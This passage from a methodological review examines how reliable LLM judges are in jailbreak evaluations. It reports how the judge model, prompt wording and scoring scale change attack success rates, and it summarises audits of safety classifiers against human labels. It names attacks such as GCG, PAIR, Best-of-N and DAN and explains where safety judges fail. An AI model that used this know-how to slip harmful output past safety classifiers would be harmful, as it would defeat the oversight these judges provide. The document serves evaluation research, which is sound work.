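In the red-team study, the result of a re-scoring check depends heavily on which of the five judges are compared. The overall rates differ by at least 38 points in the four pairs that include Gemini, and by no more than about 8 points in the other six. Authors who had tried only GPT-6 Astra Pro and Qwen3.8 Max would have found rates of 66.5% and 66.0%, and could honestly have written that the overall rate hardly depends on the judge. Readers can see the disagreement because this study published all five rates, but they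 can't detect it when authors try several judges and report only the most favourable result.

Authors can also select the direction of a result through their choice of judge or pass mark. Suppose two defences are equally good, and each judge is equally likely to favour either one. If five judges made independent errors, there would be a 97% chance that at least one favoured the authors' defence. Real judges score the same responses and share some errors, so the true chance is lower, but each extra judge or pass mark still gives the authors another chance to find a favourable result. In the Bengali benchmark, the choice between two published definitions of success determines whether formal Bengali looks more or less dangerous than English.

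This can happen without bad faith. Authors may pick a second judge because it's cheap or familiar, or discard one that disagrees because its verdicts look wrong, and they may be right to discard it. But if they look for faults only in the judges that contradict their result, the remaining judges will agree with it more often than they should. Papers whose main result failed the check may also never be published in that form, so published checks will look more reassuring than all the checks researchers ran.

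Authors can make their checks much more convincing by choosing the second judge, the responses and the pass mark before they see any of the second judge's scores, and by reporting every judge they tried. They should also re-score their paper's main comparison. Islam and colleagues could do this by reporting Gemini's ASRs for formal and casual Bengali, which they can calculate from the verdicts they already have.

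## Experiments that vary the judge, its instructions and its scale

Several 2026 experiments vary the judge's model, instructions or scoring scale more selectively than ordinary re-scoring does. In the most relevant one, rewording the judge's instructions could triple the average rate of responses judged harmful, even with the same judge model and definition of harm.

### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

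Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve prompts for a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All twelve count a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. Six are "atomic" prompts, which tell the judge to break the response into claims and assess each one. The other six are "holistic" and ask for one overall assessment. In each group, three prompts give the judge an expert persona ("identity") and three don't ("neutral"). Each set of three, labelled v1 to v3, differs only in wording.

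Six target models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once, apparently without a jailbreak, and the judge scored every response with every judge prompt. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt, a swing of 24.2 points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). The average swing across the six models was 13.4 points. Rewording the judge prompt without changing its structure or framing moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points.

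The differences in wording look trivial. One neutral atomic prompt begins "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness", and DeepSeek's rate with it is 17.8%. Another begins "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level", and the rate is 35.1%. (The paper describes the rest of each prompt only in outline, so differences there may have contributed.)

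The v3 prompts gave the highest average rate in all four combinations. Averaged over the six models, the rates were 11.0% with v1, 8.4% with v2 and 17.0% with v3. The deliberate design choices mattered less. The rate was 13.6% with holistic prompts and 10.7% with atomic ones, and 12.9% with neutral prompts and 11.4% with those that had a persona. Zhang suggests that the v3 wording makes the judge stricter, but the experiment doesn't show which words do this.

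Zhang set the judge's temperature to 0, which minimises randomness, but didn't run any prompt twice, so some verdicts may have changed by chance. Chance can't explain the large swings, because if 7% of verdicts on 400 responses flipped at random, with either direction equally likely, the harmful rate would typically move by only about 1.3 points. But it could explain much of GPT-4.1's 2.1-point swing, because random variation alone almost always produces a gap between the highest and lowest of twelve rates.

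### The same ranking at three times the rate

Zhang's results include a good example of why a rank correlation can't establish levels. These are the harmful rates with the atomic identity prompt v2 and the holistic neutral prompt v3:

| Target model | Atomic identity v2 | Holistic neutral v3 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | +2.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | +13.6 |
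| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | +17.0 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | +14.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | +24.2 |
| Mean | 5.7% | 17.6% | +11.9 |

Both prompts rank the six models identically, so Spearman's ρ is 1, and Pearson's r is about 0.94. But the mean harmful rate is three times as high with the second prompt, so a paper that reported only these coefficients would make the result seem much more robust than it is. If models needed a harmful rate below 20% to pass, all six would pass under the first prompt and only three under the second.

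The differences between models also change with the prompt. GPT-4.1 and Kimi are 0.7 points apart under the first prompt and 12.3 under the second, because the second prompt leads the judge to flag about 54 more of Kimi's 400 responses but only about 8 more of GPT-4.1's. No single offset or multiplier converts the first prompt's scores into the second's, since the increase ranges from 0 to 24 points and the ratio from 1 to about 4.5. If each prompt had the same error rates for every model, GPT-4.1 and Kimi would have stayed close together. The error rates of at least one prompt must therefore differ between models, probably because some models write many more borderline responses than others.

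These two prompts have the lowest and highest average rates of the twelve, so most pairs differ less. But a benchmark normally uses one prompt, and its results don't show whether that prompt is typical or extreme.

### Which parts of the ranking move

Kendall's τ between the rankings from two prompts averages 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changes order between prompts. The changes mostly involve models with similar harmful rates. DeepSeek has the highest rate under every prompt.

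The least stable pair is GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang repeatedly drew a new set of requests at random from the original 400, and this pair reversed in 83.6% of the resamples. A resample counts as a reversal if any two of the twelve prompts put the models in opposite orders, so a close pair has many chances to reverse. In the original data, GLM-5 has the higher harmful rate under nine prompts and Claude under two, with one tie. Two prompts chosen at random would give opposite orders 27% of the time. Claude's rate also never exceeds GLM-5's by more than 1.8 points, so it is more accurate to say that some prompts show a difference between the two models and others show little or none.

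Prompt structure affects the gap between GLM-5 and Claude more than it affects the overall rate. GLM-5's rate is 2 to 7 points above Claude's under all six atomic prompts, but within 2 points of it, in either direction, under the holistic ones. A developer could therefore make Claude look safer than GLM-5 by choosing an atomic prompt. Claude was also the judge, and any tendency to favour its own responses would affect all twelve prompts, so comparing the prompts can't rule out that bias.

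Zhang describes MiniMax as reliably the safest model, but the resampling doesn't fully support this. MiniMax and GPT-4.1 reversed in 51.5% of resamples.

The instability is also concentrated in one kind of request. The harmful rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points across prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they contribute roughly 10 of the 12 points by which the average rate moved. (This is a rough estimate. The category averages imply an overall rate of about 9%, whereas the main results give 12%.)

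Zhang's explanation is that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. The shared definition probably makes this worse. Its test, "actionable information", is sensible for weapon-making instructions but hard to apply to song lyrics, so the judge has to decide for itself what counts.

The rate for harassment was 0% under every prompt. The judge may be very consistent about harassment, or the models may simply have refused nearly all of these requests, leaving nothing to disagree about. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which is large relative to its average of 5.5%, so the prompt still matters to someone mainly concerned with those risks.

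### Changing the judge model and the prompt together

Zhang ran a supplementary experiment with three judge models. Claude used the atomic v1 and v2 prompts, MiniMax M2 used the holistic v1 and v2 prompts, and GLM-5 used all the v3 prompts. Average agreement between configurations was lower than with Claude alone (a kappa of 0.47 compared with 0.62), and the rankings were less stable (a τ of 0.74 compared with 0.89).

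This design confounds the judge with the prompt, since each judge had its own set of prompts. GLM-5 produced the highest harmful rates, which might suggest that it's the strictest judge. But the v3 prompts also gave the highest rates when Claude used them. The main experiment had Claude score responses with all twelve prompts, so we can compare each judge with Claude on the same prompts:

| Prompts | Judge in the supplement | Mean rate in the supplement | Claude's mean rate in the main experiment |
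|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic v1 and v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Holistic v1 and v2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| All v3 | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

With the same prompts, GLM-5 flagged fewer responses than Claude, so its high rate in the supplement seems to come from the v3 wording. MiniMax was also about 3 points more lenient than Claude. Averaged over the six target models, replacing the judge model mattered less than replacing v1 or v2 with v3, but these averages can hide larger changes for individual targets. Zhang acknowledges that having all three judges use all twelve prompts would be a cleaner design.

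### Separating wording from run-to-run noise

Zhang did not include a repeat run, so we can't tell how many individual verdicts changed because of the wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) included repeat runs for 25 judges, though on tasks unrelated to safety. Each judge scored an item twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded version. The effect of rewording is how much less often a judge's verdicts match across the two versions than across two runs of the same instruction.

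When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points more than repetition did. The extra drop was 6 points for yes/no questions about facts, and 3 to 5 points when the judge chose between two texts. After the analysis allowed for the weaknesses that judges from the same company probably share, only the drops for coherence ratings and yes/no questions were clearly larger than the 2 points that the researchers had set as meaningful.

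Llama 3.3 70B gave the same coherence rating 99% of the time when the instruction was repeated exactly, but only 77% of the time when it was reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating 67% of the time with an identical instruction and 62% with a reworded one, so most of its instability did not come from the wording. Without the repeat run, DeepSeek would have looked more sensitive to wording than Llama, although the evidence of sensitivity is much stronger for Llama.

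Safety judges show the same pattern. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave judges rewritten versions of a safety policy with the same content. Moving the exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the judge's normal variation. The rewrites had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Each one changed 7–9% of its verdicts, which at first made it look like the least stable judge, but 6.8% changed even when the policy stayed the same, leaving an effect of 1.1%.

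Another way to reduce noise is to run each prompt many times and compare the majority verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did this for two equivalent prompts, using two judges and ten questions, with 20 runs of each combination. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. With so few pairs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

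These studies all assume that the reworded instructions mean the same thing, which is hard to guarantee. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after finding several errors, including an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers. In the new version, an automated check covers the permitted answers and their meanings, but no independent person has confirmed that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement. If the wording subtly changes the question, a judge that changes its verdict may be following its instructions correctly.

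### Replacing rules with a language model

Replacing a fixed rule with a language model is a much larger change. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested this with garak, an open-source scanner that runs many kinds of attack and reports an ASR for each. About 82% of its built-in evaluators are rules, such as searching for particular phrases. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three target models, three times each, which produced about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. They compared garak's verdicts with those of Grok 4.1, which used one general rubric for every category.

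The rule and Grok disagreed on between 1.3% and 97% of responses, depending on the category. Disagreement was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. Erez and colleagues describe these six as nearly random, which does not fit the category with 97% disagreement. Reversing every verdict from the rule there would almost reproduce Grok's, so the two probably apply opposite criteria for success.

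The study is strong evidence that a scanner's ASR depends on its evaluator. It is weaker evidence about the effect of switching between two language model judges, because most of its comparisons are between a rule and a language model, which differ in almost every way. Many of its categories, such as tests of whether a model invents software packages, also aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense.

The paper also claims that scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. The researchers calculated the share of responses on which Grok disagrees with a third evaluator, then added it to and subtracted it from Grok's ASR. This is the worst case, in which every disagreement goes the same way, so the actual change may be much smaller.

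Erez and colleagues report that replacing the rules with Grok raises accuracy from 72% to 89% in the 22 categories with substantial disagreement. They measure accuracy as agreement with the third evaluator, GPT-5.2, which, like Grok, used a general rubric. Two language models given a similar question may agree partly because they interpret it the same way. GPT-5.2 agreed with one person's labels on 93% of 200 responses, but that person was the paper's first author.

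The results for individual categories are more informative than the average. These are some of the agreement rates with GPT-5.2:

| Attack category | Garak's evaluator | Grok 4.1 | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% | 96% | 86% |
| DAN (a role-play jailbreak) | 66% | 92% | 78% | 77% |
| TAP (an automated jailbreak search) | 82% | 75% | 85% | 94% |
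| Leak replay | 88% | 79% | 61% | 57% |

Garak's evaluators did better than Grok in four categories, including the last two in the table. Among the language models, Phi-4 agrees with GPT-5.2 much more often than Grok does on TAP, but less often on DAN. Averaging over a whole scan hides these differences, and a judge that works well for one attack may be a poor choice for another. The differences can also change which attack looks most effective.

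### Disagreement across criteria and kinds of harm

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models the same instructions and the same responses from GPT-4o mini. The judges answered six yes/no questions about each response, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. One set of prompts contained 300 requests for advice in regulated fields or for decisions about people, such as whether someone should get a credit card. Another set contained 56 prompts about violence and other overt harms.

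The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two judges. On whether the English responses were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the violence set and −0.04 for the advice set, even though raw agreement on the advice set was 74%. The judges called most of that advice safe, so they would often have agreed by chance.

Much of the disagreement comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't advise people in regulated fields. The paper's pairwise figures, averaged over six languages, imply that the other five judges agreed with one another about 93% of the time. Their average kappa was only about 0.07, however, so they agreed that nearly every response was safe but not on which few were unsafe.

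Haiku disagrees with the other five judges, which may be because it applied one of the instructions' examples of unsafe content more literally: "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". Removing Haiku would raise raw agreement, but Haiku might be the judge that follows the rubric most closely.

The paper concludes that judges are more reliable on overt harms. That may be true, but GPT-4o mini refused most of the violent requests, and judges recognise refusals easily. Their agreement on whether a response was a refusal was very high in this set, with an alpha of 0.90 in English. Testing whether the kind of harm matters would require responses to violent requests that vary as much as the financial advice did.

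The language of the response can also affect the verdict. GPT-4o mini gave one person a predicted credit score without any warning or explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the English response safe but rated its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning. Such differences could distort a comparison between jailbreaks in different languages, even with the same judge throughout. The researchers used the judges' default temperature settings and did not rerun them on identical text, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

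### Changing only the scoring scale

The number range in a judge's instructions can also affect its scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested 13 ranges, including 0 to 1, 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, while keeping the judge, the responses and the rest of the prompt the same. They then rescaled all the scores to a 0 to 100 range. Their eight benchmarks cover maths, science, code, instruction following, conversation and writing, but not safety.

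Rescaled scores differed between scoring ranges. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GPT-5-mini's average score was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and 88.3 with 0.3 to 0.7. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the averages for 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 were almost the same (83.2 and 82.5), but 24% of individual scores moved by more than 10 points. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0 to 5 scale can move a score by at most 10 points, so it can't explain these larger changes. Some of them may be noise, which the experiment can't measure because it has no repeat run.

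GPT-5-mini's apparent tendency to give round numbers explains the most extreme results. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That score is 80% of the way up the range, so a response that would get full marks on a normal scale ends up with 80. With a range of 6 to 7, the most common score was also 7.0, which counts as 100.

The same mechanism could matter with ordinary scales, although no sensible jailbreak evaluation would use a range of 6.2 to 7.2. If only the maximum score counts as a successful jailbreak, a judge that tends to give 5 out of 5 on one scale and 95 out of 100 on another would produce very different ASRs from nearly identical scores. For the 6.2 to 7.2 range, explicitly telling the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum score cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 65% to 3% on maths problems, but only from 97%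 to 72% on Arena-Hard. Harmfulness is usually a matter of judgement, like answer quality in Arena-Hard, so the smaller improvement is probably the better guide for jailbreak evaluations.

The effect of changing the scale also depends on the judge. Changing the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, but 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Testing a change of scale with one judge therefore gives little evidence of how it would affect another judge's scores.

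The rankings were much more stable than the scores. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score eight models on two benchmarks with six of the ranges, and the models ranked in the same order with every range. The least conventional ranges lowered the average Arena-Hard score by nearly 10 points, yet even two models only 2 points apart kept their order. But the eight models varied widely in quality, with rescaled scores from 42 to 96 when the judge used the 0 to 5 range, so this isn't a demanding test of whether rankings of similar models survive a change of range.

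### Which configuration is right

Experiments that change only one part of the judge can show that this part caused a difference in results, provided they allow for noise. Zhang's experiment shows that the wording of the judge's prompt alone can move a harmful rate by 20 points. It can't show whether DeepSeek's true rate is closer to 13% or 37%. The true rate could also lie outside that range, because all twelve prompts use the same model, and its mistakes might affect every result. Zhang suggests that benchmarks report the range across several prompts. This would be more informative than a single number, but the range isn't a confidence interval for the true rate. The average across the twelve prompts isn't necessarily correct either, because it depends on which prompts the researcher wrote.

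Choosing between two judge configurations requires human labels only for the responses on which their verdicts differ. When two yes/no verdicts agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so they can't show which configuration is more accurate. For example, with the two prompts from the earlier table, the judge flags about 136 and 422 of 2,400 responses, so the verdicts differ on at least 286. If they differ on exactly 286 and people call 100 of those harmful, the judge is wrong on 100 of them with the first prompt and 186 with the second, so it is more accurate with the first.

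If the verdicts on all the other responses were correct, the true harmful rate would be (136 + 100) / 2,400, or 9.8%, and neither prompt's rate would be close to it. To check those other verdicts, people would also have to label a sample of the responses on which the judges agree.

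## Audits of judges against human labels

Agreement between jailbreak judges and human labels ranges from over 90% to barely better than chance, sometimes for the same judge. Some judges are better than others, but much of the range seems to come from which responses people labelled.

### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues suspected that many published success rates were too high. One earlier study had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and printed the opening of a response about building a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the full responses gave only vague advice to plan the device, gather materials and test it, with nothing an attacker could use.

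To see which judges notice the difference, they collected responses to 60 forbidden requests, using 17 jailbreaks. Few of these worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so they added Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, to get enough harmful responses. Five paid labellers rated each response from 1 to 5 for how much it would help someone with the harmful goal. The researchers took the median rating, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and compared nine automated judges with the resulting 1,361 scores. These are six of them:

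| Judge | Average bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, responses with some harm | Spearman's ρ over jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier rubric | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
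| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

The published averages imply that about three quarters of the responses had a human score of 0, so each judge's overall error depends mostly on how it scores harmless responses. The moderation service misses most of the harm but still has a lower overall error than GPT-4 with the earlier rubric. On responses with some harm, that GPT-4 judge is about as accurate as the StrongREJECT rubric, but it gives harmless responses an average score of about 0.28, compared with 0.04 for StrongREJECT.

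The last column compares the judges' rankings of the 17 jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human ranking. With so few jailbreaks, the approximate 95% interval around the rubric's 0.85 runs from 0.62 to 0.94, which is too wide to distinguish the rubric from the HarmBench classifier. Both match the human ranking much more closely than text matching does.

StrongREJECT also had an advantage because its rubric and the labellers' instructions both reward useful answers. The moderation service looks for harmful language, so some of its "errors" arise because it measures something different. The HarmBench classifier did almost as well as StrongREJECT, which is more impressive because it was designed to detect a model's willingness rather than its ability.

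Souly and colleagues then tested why so many judges overrate jailbreaks. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a lower score means a less useful answer, not a refusal. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. This second result therefore doesn't depend on a judge of harm.

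If the jailbreaks that best stop a model from refusing also make it less competent, a judge that mainly detects refusals will overrate them. This would explain why text matching ranked the jailbreaks in roughly the wrong order, although its correlation of −0.39 could be due to chance because there were only 17 jailbreaks.

### Choosing among six judges

*JailbreakBench* compared six judges on 300 pairs of prompts and responses. Of these, 200 came from jailbreak attempts and 100 were benign examples that resemble harmful ones, included to catch judges that flag too much. The reference label was the majority vote of three experts, who agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

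The published error rates imply that 110 of the 300 responses were harmful, which makes it possible to work out how many responses each judge flagged:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | Harmful responses missed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
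| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Text matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| Expert majority | | | | 37% |

The benchmark adopted Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Llama 3 made 28 errors and GPT-4 made 29, a difference too small to justify the choice on accuracy alone. The two judges also used different prompts, because Llama 3 often refused to act as a judge with the prompt written for GPT-4.

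Three of the judges put the success rate within about five points of the experts' figure, which is reassuring for anyone using them on a similar batch. But the benign examples may make the judges look more accurate on jailbreaks than they are. If the experts labeled all 100 benign examples as harmless, only 90 of the harmless responses came from jailbreak attempts. Llama 3's 22 false positives could all be among those 90, in which case its false positive rate on jailbreak attempts would be 24%, double its overall rate.

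### A coin flip for safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026), the most pessimistic audit so far, argues that earlier validations missed the conditions that make jailbreak responses hard to judge. Attacks can distort the text, target models write in different styles, and some kinds of harm are subtler than others.

The study ran five attacks on four open models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, using 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests. One attack repeated the plain request many times. GCG searched for adversarial suffixes, and its variant GCG-REINFORCE used a judge's scores to guide the search. PAIR had another language model rewrite the request, and Best-of-N tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of it.

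People then labelled 6,642 responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response counted as harmful from level 3, partial compliance. The research team labelled 2,370 of these and paid labellers did the rest. By this standard 1,437 responses were harmful, or 22%. (The March 2026 preprint swaps the percentages and gives the harmful share as 78%, but it also notes that each higher level has fewer responses, which fits the 22%.)

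The team tested four judges trained for safety classification: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and target, so that guessing would score 50%. The preprint gives two figures for average accuracy, 57% and 53%. The HarmBench classifier got only 45% right on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 58% on plain requests to the larger Gemma model.

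A bad threshold could produce results like these, so the team also measured AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Its scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones, so no threshold would make it reliable there.

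The individual figures are noisy. Each combination of attack and target has about 137 balanced responses on average, which gives a margin of roughly 10 points around an AUROC near 0.5 and 8 points around an accuracy. A score of 0.48 is therefore indistinguishable from chance, though the preprint describes it as worse than random guessing. The general pattern is much better supported, since it appears across all four judges and thousands of labels.

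These errors matter most for Best-of-N, the attack that fell from first to last in one comparison after the precision correction discussed earlier. That correction suits an attack that stops at its first flagged response. If the attack collects several, the chance that at least one is harmful can be much higher than the precision. With a precision of 20% and independent errors, five flagged responses have a 67% chance of including a harmful one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. This helps less if the judge tends to repeat the same mistake on a request.

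### Only flagged responses got labels

The team first scored every response with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, then sent labellers only those that scored above 0.5 rather than a random sample. They did this because most jailbreak attempts fail, and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget.

This choice can explain why a judge agrees with people 90% of the time in one study and 50% in another. Suppose a hypothetical judge recognises every refusal and flags everything else as harmful. It scores 1,000 responses, of which 600 are refusals, 300 are harmful, and 100 are harmless but not refusals, such as rambling or useless answers. The judge labels 900 correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.93.

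On a test set without refusals, made up of 100 of the harmful responses and the 100 useless ones, the same judge flags all 200 responses. Its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC is 0.5. Both results are correct, but the 90% mostly measures how well the judge spots refusals, while the 50% measures whether it can tell harmful responses from useless ones.

Filtering with StrongREJECT is stricter than removing refusals, because it keeps a harmless response only if StrongREJECT mistakenly scored it as harmful. If judges tend to make mistakes on the same responses, the other judges will do badly on those that remain. Filtering also narrows the range of responses, which lowers correlations, as described earlier for Bland and Altman's breathing meters. The paper finds no clear relationship between the judges' scores and the human ratings, even after averaging the judges, and finds that responses don't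 become more harmful as an attack progresses. Both findings are less surprising in a sample with few plain refusals, and the paper suggests the filter as a reason for the second.

The HarmBench classifier's agreement with human majority labels varied widely by sample. It was about 90% on the 596 responses from the classifier's own validation set, 78% in *JailbreakBench*, and 45% to 58% in the two combinations just mentioned. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the poor results to shifts in attacks, models and topics. These probably contribute, but the 45% comes from plain requests with no adversarial text, so strange attack outputs can't be the whole explanation. Putting the *JailbreakBench* responses through the same StrongREJECT filter could help separate the causes. If the judges fell to near chance there too, selection would be the main reason.

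The audit is still relevant to real evaluations. An attack that generates thousands of responses and keeps whichever one a judge flags produces a sample like the audit's, because it searches for text that the judge wrongly flags. Accuracy on flagged responses is a better guide for that kind of attack, while accuracy on a mixed batch is a better guide for a simple evaluation with one response per request.

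The 22% harmful share is also StrongREJECT's precision on this sample. It isn't an estimate for ordinary evaluations, because the team aimed for enough responses from every combination of attack and target, and some requests contributed far more responses than others. StrongREJECT is meant to require useful content, whereas these labellers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the content was wrong, so its precision against their labels should have been high. It was low, so many of StrongREJECT's verdicts were probably mistakes by either definition.

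### When the panel agrees

The same audit tests something that matters directly for re-scoring, which is whether agreement between judges is a sign that they are right. It measures agreement on each response with a judge concordance score. If p is the share of judges that flag the response, the score is

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where a term with p = 0 or 1 − p = 0 counts as 0. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0.

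For each of the 100 requests, the team compared the average concordance with the judges' average accuracy and found no reliable relationship. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Re-scoring those responses with a second judge from the panel would have shown very high agreement.

The team also tested each judge on the responses that the other three had got wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on these responses. Their accuracy would not have dropped if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. On responses that exactly one of the other judges got right, the tested judge's accuracy was between 34% and 45%. The authors conclude that the difficult responses are hard for judges in general. They released 971 responses that at most one judge got right as a test set called JudgeStressTest.

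The published figures don't rule out a simpler explanation. Suppose four judges each independently flag 80% of responses at random. On a sample that is half harmful and half harmless, each judge is right half the time. When three of them are all wrong about a response, it is almost certainly a harmless one that they flagged, and the fourth judge has an 80% chance of flagging it too. The fourth judge's accuracy on those responses is therefore about 21%, in line with the paper's results, even though the judges share no ranking of which responses are worse.

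Reporting the test separately for harmful and harmless responses would distinguish these cases. In the random example, each judge's accuracy on harmless responses would be 20% regardless of how the other judges scored them. If accuracy within each group still fell when the others erred, the judges would be failing on the same particular responses. Either explanation is a problem for re-scoring, because judges that all flag most harmless non-refusals will produce similarly inflated success rates.

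The paper's proposed remedy is ReliableBench, which keeps only the 41 requests on which the judges did best. This raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but some of the gain is luck, because the team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. ReliableBench also doesn't measure whatever the other 59 requests tested.

### Harm that the judge missed

Labelling only flagged responses can reveal false positives but says nothing about harm that the first judge missed.

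How much harm this leaves out depends partly on how many responses the judge didn't flag. If a share f of the responses is flagged, a share h₁ of those is harmful and a share h₀ of the unflagged ones is harmful, then

true rate = f × h₁ + (1 − f) × h₀

Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 responses, and 110 of those (22%) are harmful. If 1% of the other 9,500 are also harmful, an audit of only the flagged responses misses 95 harmful ones, nearly half the total. The effect on an ASR that counts requests may be smaller, since some of the missed responses will belong to requests on which the attack had already succeeded.

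Labelling every unflagged response would be wasteful, but labelling a random sample is practical. If people check 300 of them and find none harmful, the rate among the rest is probably below about 1% (the usual upper 95% confidence limit is 3 divided by the sample size). In the example, there could still be 95 harmful responses, so a benchmark with many unflagged responses needs a larger sample.

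Judges probably miss some harmful responses in jailbreak evaluations. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of responses could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24, or 24 more misses per 100 harmful responses. If a new target model writes in a style that the judge handles badly, the model will look safer than it is. Human labels on only the flagged responses would not reveal this, because the missed responses are not flagged.

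### Evidence on newer judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* claims generally that judges perform close to chance, but it tested four specialised classifiers and no general-purpose model with a rubric. This matters because GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors as the HarmBench classifier on the *JailbreakBench* responses. Newer models may be better still at telling useful instructions from empty ones, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

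The human evidence for newer judges discussed so far is encouraging but thin. In the scanner study described earlier, GPT-5.2 agreed with one author's labels on 93% of 200 responses. If most of those responses were easy, that figure could mask the same weakness as the older validations did, so it doesn't show how well the model would judge responses that have already fooled another judge.

*Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool whose code RAND publishes, tests judges on automatically edited responses, which requires fewer human labels. Some edits preserve the meaning, so the judge's score should stay the same, and others change the meaning, so the score should change. In preliminary experiments with four judges on four benchmarks, which covered safety, persuasion, misuse and agents, no judge was reliable throughout, and changes in formatting or length were enough to cause failures. Tests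 like this can find a judge's weaknesses, but they can't estimate its error rates on real jailbreak responses, because the edits are artificial and the tester chooses their mix.

### How far people agree

All of these audits treat human labels as the truth. The best argument for this is that people agree with each other far more often than the weaker judges agree with them. The *JailbreakBench* experts agreed about 95% of the time. In the coin-flip audit, the team reviewed 90 of the paid labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their harmful-or-harmless verdicts. Those 90 came from responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so if the figure is representative, ambiguity can't explain why the judges did so badly on the flagged responses. But the check was small, and reviewing someone else's label may be less demanding than labelling independently.

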